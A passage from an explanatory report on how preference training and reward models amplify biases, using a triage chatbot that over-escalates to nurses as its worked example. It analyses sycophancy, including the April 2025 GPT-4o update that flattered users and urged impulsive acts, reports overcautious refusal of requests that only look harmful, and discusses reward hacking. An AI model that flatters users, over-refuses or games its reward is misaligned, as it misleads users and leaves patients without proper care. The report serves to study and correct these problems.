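where ln is the natural logarithm. A preference of 60% therefore corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If all escalating answers have one score and all replies another, that difference is the reward gap.

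### From rewards to a trained model

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to message x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability under the base policy. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the base policy. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving.

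The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows with its reward:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z.

Z is the average weight of the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy is the best by rewriting the quantity that training maximizes as a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between π and this policy. The divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when the divergence is zero. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the same unique solution, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

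With only two kinds of answer, Z cancels out:

odds of escalating after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap).

The chatbot's odds of escalating start at 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.667. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, which raises them to 1, or a 50% chance.

| β | Reviewers prefer escalation in 60% of pairs | Reviewers prefer escalation in 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
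| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% |
| 5 | 84% | 8% |

If training pushes a mild preference hard enough, the chatbot will escalate far more often than the 60% rate at which the reviewers favour escalation. Training also does not stop at the outside standard when reviewers lean the right way. A β of about 3.3 would bring the chatbot to 15%, but at β = 5 it escalates only 81 messages in 1,000, so it must miss at least 69 of the 150 that need a nurse.

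Three rounds of training at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 3, provided each round starts from the model the previous round produced and uses the same rewards. A developer who retrains every few months with modest settings can therefore end up with a large shift in the model's behavior.

Even a preference too small for the reviewer test to detect can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of reviewers who are normally evenly split but make a fifth of their judgments under strain, which shifts those judgments by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference from 50% to 53% and adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At β = 5, that would take the chatbot from 40% to 55%. Distinguishing 53% from an even split takes more than 1,000 independent judgments.

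These values of β are not extreme. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ran experiments at the equivalent of β = 1, 2 and 10 (they use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here). At 10, the formula puts the chatbot at 97%. The effect of a given β depends on the reward model's scale, so a developer can't simply reuse a value from someone else's work.

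### The covariance theorem

Real answers differ in more than whether they escalate, and their scores vary accordingly. The main theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this case. Let g(x, y) be 1 if the answer escalates and 0 if it replies. For any message and any β,

change in the probability of escalating = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z.

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers. It equals the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if escalating answers tend to have larger weights than replies.

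The simple example gives the same result as before. Only differences between scores matter, so we can give replies a score of 0 and escalations a score of 0.405. At β = 1 their weights are 1 and 1.5, and the average weight Z is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The average of g times the weight is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the product of the two averages is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. The covariance is the difference, 0.12, and dividing it by 1.2 gives a rise of 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%.

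Another form of the theorem separates the model's part from the reward's. Let p be the chance that the base policy escalates, m₁ the average weight of its escalating answers and m₀ the average weight of its replies. Then

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z.

Escalation grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller.

When β is small, the weight e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the formula reduces to

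change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap.

For weak training, then, the developer needs to know only whether escalating answers have the higher average score. The approximation gives a rise of 9.7 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 10. But for reviewers who prefer escalation in 40% of pairs, it gives an impossible escalation rate of −9% at β = 5. The theorem guarantees the direction of the change only up to some unspecified value of β.

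To study only needless escalation, the developer can set g to 1 when the chatbot escalates a message it should have answered, and to 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy similarly, counting it only when the user's belief is false.

### Messages on which the model has already made up its mind

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.24 when the chatbot escalates 40% of the time, but only about 0.01 when it escalates 1% or 99% of the time. At those extremes, comparisons provide little training signal.

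An overall escalation rate of 40% doesn't show how the probability varies between messages. Instead of having a 40% chance of escalating every message, the chatbot might escalate 400 of the 1,000 messages with a probability of 99% and the other 600 with a probability of 1%, for an average of 402 escalations. Under the same formula, training would change this total much less. At β = 3, reviewers who prefer replies in 60% of pairs would reduce it to 389, compared with 165 in the table for a chatbot with a 40% chance on every message. Reviewers who prefer escalation in 60% of pairs would raise it to 419, compared with 692.

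A chatbot that almost always makes the same choice therefore changes little in response to either kind of feedback, including the corrective kind. Comparisons also become less useful. If the chatbot escalates a message 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs of its answers contain one escalation and one reply, and the other pairs give the reward model no direct information about which of the two is better. The developer can find out how consistently the chatbot chooses by running each message about 20 times.

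Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the trained model ignores an option that many reviewers favour because the base policy almost never produced it. They generated pairs of answers with the language model Llama-2-7B and found that one answer was often far more probable than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length. Those were probabilities of exact texts, whereas the probability of escalating is the sum of the probabilities of thousands of different wordings, so it may be less extreme.

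They regard the mismatch between a model and its reviewers as a bias in the method. With an ordinary penalty, the trained model matches the reviewers only if β = 1 and the base policy is evenly split. They propose a different penalty that produces a match from any starting point. But when reviewers share the model's bias, the developer doesn't want a match. Matching reviewers who prefer escalation in 40% of pairs would leave the chatbot's escalation rate unchanged.

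### What counts as a bias in the reviewers

So far, every escalating answer has had the same chance of beating every reply. Shapira and colleagues also ask which property of the reviewers' choices produces a reward gap when that chance varies. Only *mixed pairs*, which contain one escalating answer and one reply, matter here. The researchers' bias statistic, B, is the average of ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs, where P is the proportion of reviewers who prefer the escalating answer in each pair. If the reviewers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the reward gap equals B.

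B can be negative even when escalation wins most mixed pairs, because the logarithm gives great weight to near-unanimous choices. Suppose nine out of ten escalating answers simply pass the message to a nurse, and reviewers prefer these to a reply 60% of the time. The tenth also tells the patient to call an ambulance, and reviewers prefer it only 1% of the time. Escalation wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or −0.095, so very weak training would make the chatbot escalate slightly less.

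Stronger training would instead raise the escalation rate. At β = 1, the formula with m₁ and m₀ gives a rate of 47%, up from 40%. Training almost eliminates ambulance answers, and ordinary referrals then replace some of the replies. The effect switches from a decrease to an increase at a β of only about 0.1, so in this example the simple count of wins is a better guide than the average reward. A developer should calculate both, along with m₁ and m₀ at the β that the training will use.

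Reward models also fit reviewers' choices imperfectly. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the reviewers' actual preference and the one the reward model predicts. If all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward gap ≥ B − ε ÷ (δ × (1 − δ)).

With B = 0.405 and preferences between 10% and 90%, the gap is guaranteed to be at least 0.07 if the average error is 3 percentage points. If the average error is 4 points, the gap is no longer guaranteed to be positive. The paper gives an example with four possible answers in which B is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066.

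### Rare answers with very high rewards

Because the weights grow exponentially with reward, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose that reviewers prefer a reply to an ordinary escalation 60% of the time, so replies score 0.405 and ordinary escalations score 0. One escalation in a hundred, perhaps a warmly worded one that lists frightening possibilities, scores 3. Reviewers would prefer it to a reply 93% of the time, but such escalations are so rare that reviewers would still prefer the reply in almost 60% of all comparisons between a reply and an escalation.

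At β = 1, training lowers the chatbot's escalation rate from 40% to 35%. At β = 2, the rate rises to 60%, and at β = 3 it reaches 94%, nearly all of it from answers that the chatbot hardly ever gave before training. The reviewers' judgments are the same throughout, but as the developer trains harder, the feedback goes from correcting the bias to confirming it. A rare but excellent reply could cause the opposite reversal, as in Shapira and colleagues' example.

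The penalty for moving away from the base policy doesn't always prevent this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward models whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They proved that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, but they warned that future ones might. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that the usual penalty is an average, so it may not grow in proportion when a few rare answers become much more common. A harsher penalty on such jumps limits how far the reward can inflate.

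A small sample of answers can easily miss the problem. If a type of answer makes up 1% of the escalating answers to a message, a sample of 64 escalating answers has a 53% chance of containing none of that type. The developer should draw several hundred answers for at least some messages and read the ones with the highest scores.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use the reward model without training the chatbot further. The chatbot writes N drafts for each message, and the service uses the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. Let U(y) be the proportion of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. Shapira and colleagues prove that

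change in the probability of escalating = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)).

This has the same structure as the theorem for training, with N in the role of β. But U depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. If every escalation outscores every reply, the chatbot escalates unless all N drafts are replies. The probability of escalating is then 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64% for two drafts and 87% for four.

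Scores usually overlap, which weakens the effect. Suppose an escalation outscores a reply only 60% of the time. With two drafts, both escalate in 16% of cases and exactly one does in 48%. The chatbot then escalates about 45% of the time (0.16 + 0.48 × 0.6).

### Why corrections have a different effect

If the reviewers write corrections instead of making comparisons, and they escalate 35% of the messages, a chatbot that imitates them well will also escalate about 35%. That is slightly better than 40%, but still 200 more escalations per 1,000 messages than under the cost rule. More corrections from the same people would only bring the rate closer to 35%.

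Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how closely imitation reproduces people's answers. They trained four language models on responses to three large social surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question were identical. Before training, three of the models gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people would. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level. In a second test, on programs that people had written, some models started out too varied and others too uniform, and both kinds moved towards the human level.

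Their measure gives the same value for a model that escalates 35% of messages as for one that escalates 65%, since two answers match equally often in both cases. Their theory supports the prediction better. It uses a standard inequality: the escalation rates of the model and the reviewers can't differ by more than √(KL ÷ 2), where KL is the divergence from the reviewers' answers to the model's. If imitation reduces that divergence to 0.005, the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

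The next table compares the two kinds of feedback for reviewers who favour escalation equally often in both tasks. The chatbot starts at 40% each time.

| How often reviewers favour escalation | After corrections | After comparisons, β = 1 | After comparisons, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 35% | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 45% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 69% |

Like the practice nurses in the reviewer test, reviewers who favour escalation 45% of the time make the chatbot escalate more with their corrections and less with their comparisons.

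Comparisons reduce the chatbot's bias more than corrections do in the first three rows, but they are riskier. If reviewers favour escalation 20% of the time, which is close to the standard of 15%, their corrections would bring the chatbot to within 5 points of the standard. Strong training on their comparisons would make it escalate only about 10 messages in 1,000 and miss at least 140 of the 150 that need a nurse.

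The same reviewers may also choose differently when they compare replies than when they correct them. A nurse choosing between a curt draft reply and an escalation may well pick the escalation, but if allowed to write the answer, might give a fuller reply that needs no escalation. Reviewers could therefore prefer escalation in 60% of comparisons but escalate only 35% of messages in their corrections. Training on their comparisons would then bring the chatbot's escalation rate to 69% at β = 3, while training on their corrections would bring it to 35%. The developer should therefore test reviewers on the task they will actually do.

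### How well the theory predicts real models

The calculation assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that the reward model can represent any pattern of scores, and that training finds the best possible policy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems meet none of these conditions. The running example also assumes that every message has the same starting probability and, usually, that all answers of one kind get the same score. These assumptions make the predicted percentages less trustworthy than the predicted direction.

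The researchers tested the theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions from a public test set and added a user's mistaken belief. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, with a phrase such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

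On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not help within this range of sizes, although companies often use much larger ones.

To test whether the gaps predicted behaviour, the researchers divided the questions by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3. As N increased, the model became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The gaps calculated from one model's answers therefore predicted the direction of change in another's.

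This is good evidence that a reward gap changes which answers get selected, but weaker evidence about training. The same reward model measured the gap and chose the drafts. The only evidence from a trained model is that a public version of Llama 3 that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it. The researchers did not train it, so other features of its training could explain the difference. The two instructions may also have produced differences in style, and a reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would seem to favor agreement. The researchers also did not measure the bias of the people whose comparisons had trained the reward models.

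No published experiment seems to have trained a model on judgments from reviewers known to favour escalation. In the closest one, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked applications of their cost rule. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the hint about accuracy, the model invented figures and its score fell to about 84%. Imitation can clearly change how often a model escalates, but the answers used in this training came from a rule, not from biased people.

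Other studies support parts of the argument by analogy. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on feedback from different groups of people and found small differences between the resulting models. For example, models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on feedback about toxicity did not noticeably change emotional awareness, the other quality tested.

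The calculation treats each message separately, but training on one message can also change how a model answers similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models that were trained on examples of refusing harmful requests and also began to refuse more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. A chatbot that learns from reviewers to escalate chest pain might similarly start escalating heartburn, even if the reviewers never saw a message about it.

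Best-of-N lets the developer check all these assumptions with little compute. After training the reward model, but before training the chatbot, the developer can have the chatbot write 16 drafts for each of the 1,000 messages, select the highest-scoring draft for each, and count the escalations among them. If the count is well above 400, the reward model gives escalation higher scores on the messages that matter, whatever the reviewers' average preference seemed to be.

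## Finding out why the learned reward favours a bias

Suppose the best-of-N check produces 600 escalations instead of 400. The developer knows that the reward model favours escalation, but not why. The reviewers may like escalation itself because it seems safer, or they may like something that comes with it. For example, if the chatbot explains its reasons fully when it refers a patient to a nurse but answers everyone else in one curt line, reviewers who care only about clear explanations will usually choose the escalating answer.

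Training makes the chatbot escalate more in both cases, because the covariance theorem requires only that escalating answers tend to score higher. The remedies differ, though. If the nurses like escalation itself, collecting more comparisons from them won't help, so the developer has to change the reviewers, their instructions or the way training uses their judgments. If they like full explanations, they are judging well, and replacing them wouldn't fix the problem.

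Nobody seems to have separated these two causes in the case of escalation. The evidence comes from other traits. People may like sycophancy for its own sake, and length, formatting and confident wording often accompany good answers.

### Evidence that people like agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the other features held equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in unseen data from these features alone, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

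Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so any preference for agreement was mild, though strong training could still amplify it.

The regression can only adjust for the features on its list. If agreeable answers were also better in some way that GPT-4 did not record, the regression would attribute the effect of that difference to agreement.

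A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. A user stated each one and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared three answers: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

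Both corrections were true, so a preference for agreement cannot explain the whole 95%. Much of it must come from the fuller, more persuasive writing. The researchers had also used a reward model to help pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts, while people had written the bare corrections without that help.

Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction over the agreeing answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer did not confirm their own beliefs. They had no internet access, and on hard questions they probably could not tell which answer was true. A nurse with no general preference for escalation may likewise choose it because they cannot tell whether a draft reply is safe.

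When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, the chosen drafts repeated users' mistakes less often. But that kind of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The starting models and the questions differed, and the effect of a reward depends on the answers it has to choose from. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers also used drafts from a model told to be sycophantic. The draft the reward model picked from 4,096 still agreed with the user about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always favoured the truth.

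### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew is the best-known case in which user feedback may have made a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight it gives to each shapes the result. The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI was preparing in the spring of 2025 with changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

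The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

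The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, added that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers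 look good.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the thumbs-up signal. User memory may also have contributed in some cases. Still, a trial with users could not be relied on to catch the problem, because users who reward agreement with a thumbs-up will probably also like an agreeable model in a trial. A health service would repeat the mistake if it trained its chatbot on ratings from anxious patients and then checked the result with a patient satisfaction survey.

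A reward that combines several sources can also favour escalation for reasons unrelated to the nurses. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that general safety training may make chatbots overcautious in triage. A developer who combines the nurses' comparisons with a general safety signal should therefore measure the reward gap from each source separately.

### Newer measurements of sycophancy

In 2026 two research groups questioned how much of sycophancy comes from human preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people choose agreeable answers even when the user is wrong. They graded how agreeable the answers in three public datasets were, then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives these margins in percentage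 points.

| Dataset and who made the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers chose agreement mostly where it was right, but the website's users chose it most clearly where the user's moral claim was wrong, which looks much more like a liking for agreement itself. Higher stakes did not reliably make people stricter. When a claim mattered more, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the website's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers.

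A reward model can learn a bias even from correct judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that if most of the claims in a dataset are valid, people reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn that agreement is good in general. They did not test this by training a model on these datasets. The same could happen with escalation if a developer collects comparisons mainly on messages that need a nurse. The nurses making the comparisons would be right to choose escalation for those messages, but the reward model might then also give it a high score for a message about a cold.

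Written criteria can have a similar effect when AI models are the judges. The same researchers asked a language model for rubrics that reward values such as supportiveness. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such rubrics and with 20 that rewarded the opposite values. The share of answers that agreed when they should not have was 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer whose rubric rewards caution can at least read it to check whether it penalises needless referrals.

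Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They applied three measures of it after each training stage to models from three open families, with three to eight billion parameters. After the stage in which a model imitates example answers, its score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, the largest increase on questions of opinion came from a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

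These results don't rule out human preferences as a source of the bias. In all three families, the answers that preference training favoured were on average more strongly associated with the model's internal representation of sycophancy than the rejected answers were. Many of the examples that the models imitated also came from other AI models that had been through preference training, so some of the bias may have come indirectly from people's preferences. The results also may not apply to larger models.

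The finding gives the health service a reason to measure the chatbot both before and after preference training. If the chatbot already escalated 400 messages before any nurse judged its answers, the nurses did not create the bias, although their feedback may be failing to remove it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models for sycophancy and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more agreement or flattery in newer models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that in earlier work, measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of making an assertion. A test of escalation could be just as sensitive to whether the patient asks "is this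 serious?" or writes "I think this is serious".

### Traits that come with good answers

Researchers can find out whether people like a trait itself or only what comes with it by showing them two answers that differ only in that trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one of these traits, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps the side effects of rewriting from being mistaken for effects of the trait. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

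The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. People slightly disliked the traits overall. The correlation between having more of a trait and being the preferred answer was −0.12 for people but +0.36 for a strong reward model.

The reward models had probably picked up these habits from the comparisons that trained them. In a sample of 2,500 of them, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Yet people liked jargon less in the matched pairs than in those older comparisons. Jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, such as expertise. It may also be more noticeable, and more annoying, when it is the only difference between two answers.

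For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of individual pairs. The commercial models chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

People's neutrality here doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that they like agreement, because the flattering answers in this study contained effusive praise for the user's insight. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people view obsequiousness negatively, excitement positively, and uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad in itself. A test that combines these traits can show no overall preference because likes and dislikes cancel out.

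Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to score the original chosen answer higher. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models changed little. The improvement came from three traits, with disagreement falling by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

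For the other two traits, retraining increased disagreement, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured these traits more than people did to begin with. A developer who applied this method to escalation would always attach the referral to the worse answer, and the reward model might learn to penalise a referral for chest pain as well as for a cold. Before any such retraining, the developer should use matched pairs to find out whether the reward model favours escalation more than the reviewers do.

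A reward model can learn a preference of this kind from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 71,600 comparisons. For the test of lists, they first removed every answer that contained one. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the one with the list higher 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 comparisons in which the list always won, 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A few hundred comparisons from an overcautious group of nurses could in principle teach a similar preference for escalation, though a list is easier to detect than a level of urgency.

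Removing the suspect examples did not fully solve the problem, since the reward model slightly preferred bold text even when no training answer contained any. An earlier attempt by other researchers to correct several biases in a reward model had increased its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues report that people also favour lists and bold text, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. They base this on how often each format appeared in the answers people chose, so better content may explain part of the preference.

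Confident wording is a particular problem because it also makes errors harder to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then had crowdworkers look for mistakes. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

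Advice to go to hospital at once is often firmer than advice to stay at home, which usually comes with conditions about when to call back. If nurses react as the crowdworkers did, they may rate escalating answers higher for their firmness and check them less carefully. This is an argument by analogy, though, and the same study found that an unjustified refusal to answer lowered the overall rating more than any other fault did. An answer that only tells the patient to ask a nurse could instead lose points for being unhelpful.

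In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found more generally that training can strengthen a bias that raters do not favour if the bias tends to appear in higher-quality responses.

### Matched pairs for escalation

The developer can use matched pairs to find out which cause applies to the chatbot. Each pair consists of two answers to the same patient. For a cold, both answers might explain that most colds clear up within ten days, list the same warning signs, and have the same length and tone. One ends by advising rest at home, and the other by saying that a nurse will call today. A language model can produce both versions by rewriting one answer twice, as in the study of flattery and jargon, and a clinician can then check that only the endings differ.

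The nurses choose between the two answers, and the reward model scores both. The table gives the main results for messages that the chatbot should answer itself.

| Nurses choose | Reward model scores higher | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Escalation | The nurses like escalation itself, and the reward model has learned this from them. |
| Neither more often | Escalation | The reward model treats escalation as a sign of something else the nurses like, or learned to favour it from other data. |
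| The reply | Escalation | The reward model contradicts the nurses. Another reward signal or a different group of reviewers may outweigh them. |
| Escalation | Neither, or the reply | The nurses have a bias that the reward model has not learned. More comparisons could teach it. |
| Neither, or the reply | Neither, or the reply | Escalation earns no extra score by itself. If best-of-N still increases it, the chatbot's escalating drafts are better in other ways. |

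Real results will often be a mixture, which the developer can estimate with the formula that turns preferences into scores. Suppose the nurses choose escalation in 60% of ordinary comparisons but only 52% of matched pairs. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.405 and 0.08, so about a fifth of the nurses' preference comes from the escalation itself. If the reward model's average gap on the matched pairs is 0.30, it is nearly four times the gap implied by the nurses' choices. With 400 independent judgments, the nurses' true preference rate could plausibly be between 47% and 57%, which corresponds to a gap between −0.12 and 0.28. The reward model's gap is just outside that range, so the developer should collect more judgments before relying on the difference.

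Training can increase the bias even when the result is the one in the last row. Suppose that 40% of the chatbot's answers are escalations with a full explanation, 10% are replies with a full explanation and 50% are curt replies. The nurses care only about the explanation and choose a full answer over a curt one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. A reward model that learns this perfectly gives every full answer the same score, whether or not it escalates. At β = 3, training then raises the escalation rate from 40% to 76%, because it removes most of the curt replies and the chatbot wrote few replies with a full explanation to replace them.

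A reward model that scored replies only on whether they escalated would do even more harm. It would learn a gap of about 0.81 from the same nurses' preferences, and the escalation rate would reach 88%. If the chatbot instead explained all its replies as fully as its escalations, training on the nurses' preferences would leave the rate at 40%. When the replies are poor, therefore, correcting the reward model is not enough, and the chatbot must also produce good replies that can be rewarded.

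When nurses compare two answers that differ only in urgency, the purpose of the test is obvious, and they may choose the answer they think the developer wants. Mixing the matched pairs into ordinary work makes the purpose harder to spot. Alternatively, each nurse can rate only one version, though this takes more judgments because nurses differ in how generously they rate.

The two answers in a pair are also never quite equal in quality if one recommends a plainly wrong level of care, so the developer should include some messages where both answers are defensible. Yamin and colleagues describe 384 such "edge" cases, where physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether the patient needed immediate emergency care. Nurses who choose the more urgent answer only in these cases are breaking ties cautiously, whereas those who also choose it for a two-day cold have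 the bias the developer is looking for.

Some pairs should concern real emergencies, where both the nurses and the reward model ought to favour escalation strongly. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, found that they both overestimate and underestimate it. A reward model that adds the same bonus for escalation to every message needs a different correction from one that adds it only to mild cases.

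Like sycophancy, escalation combines several traits. An answer can recommend a higher level of care, use more alarming language or hand the decision to a person. Changing one trait at a time shows which ones raise the score. If alarming language does, the developer can discourage it without changing the level of care the answer recommends. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes work in which language models propose possible biases in a reward model and then test them, which may reveal traits that nobody has thought of.

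Matched pairs can also help where no outside standard exists, as in a simulated crisis. The developer can write two recommendations with the same analysis, length and firmness, one for a diplomatic protest and one for a strike, and compare the officers' choices with the reward model's scores. If the officers favour the strike only when its wording is firmer than the protest's, the developer knows that their feedback rewards firm wording rather than the strike itself. The comparison cannot settle which recommendation is right.

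## Changing the labels, the reward or the training target

Once the developer knows why the reward favours escalation, they can change how much each judgment counts, adjust the reward model's scores, or train the chatbot on the cost rule instead of on opinions. Only the cost rule has direct evidence on escalation. Researchers tested the other remedies on reasoning errors, shopping advice, sycophancy and answer length, so those results apply to escalation only by analogy.

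### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

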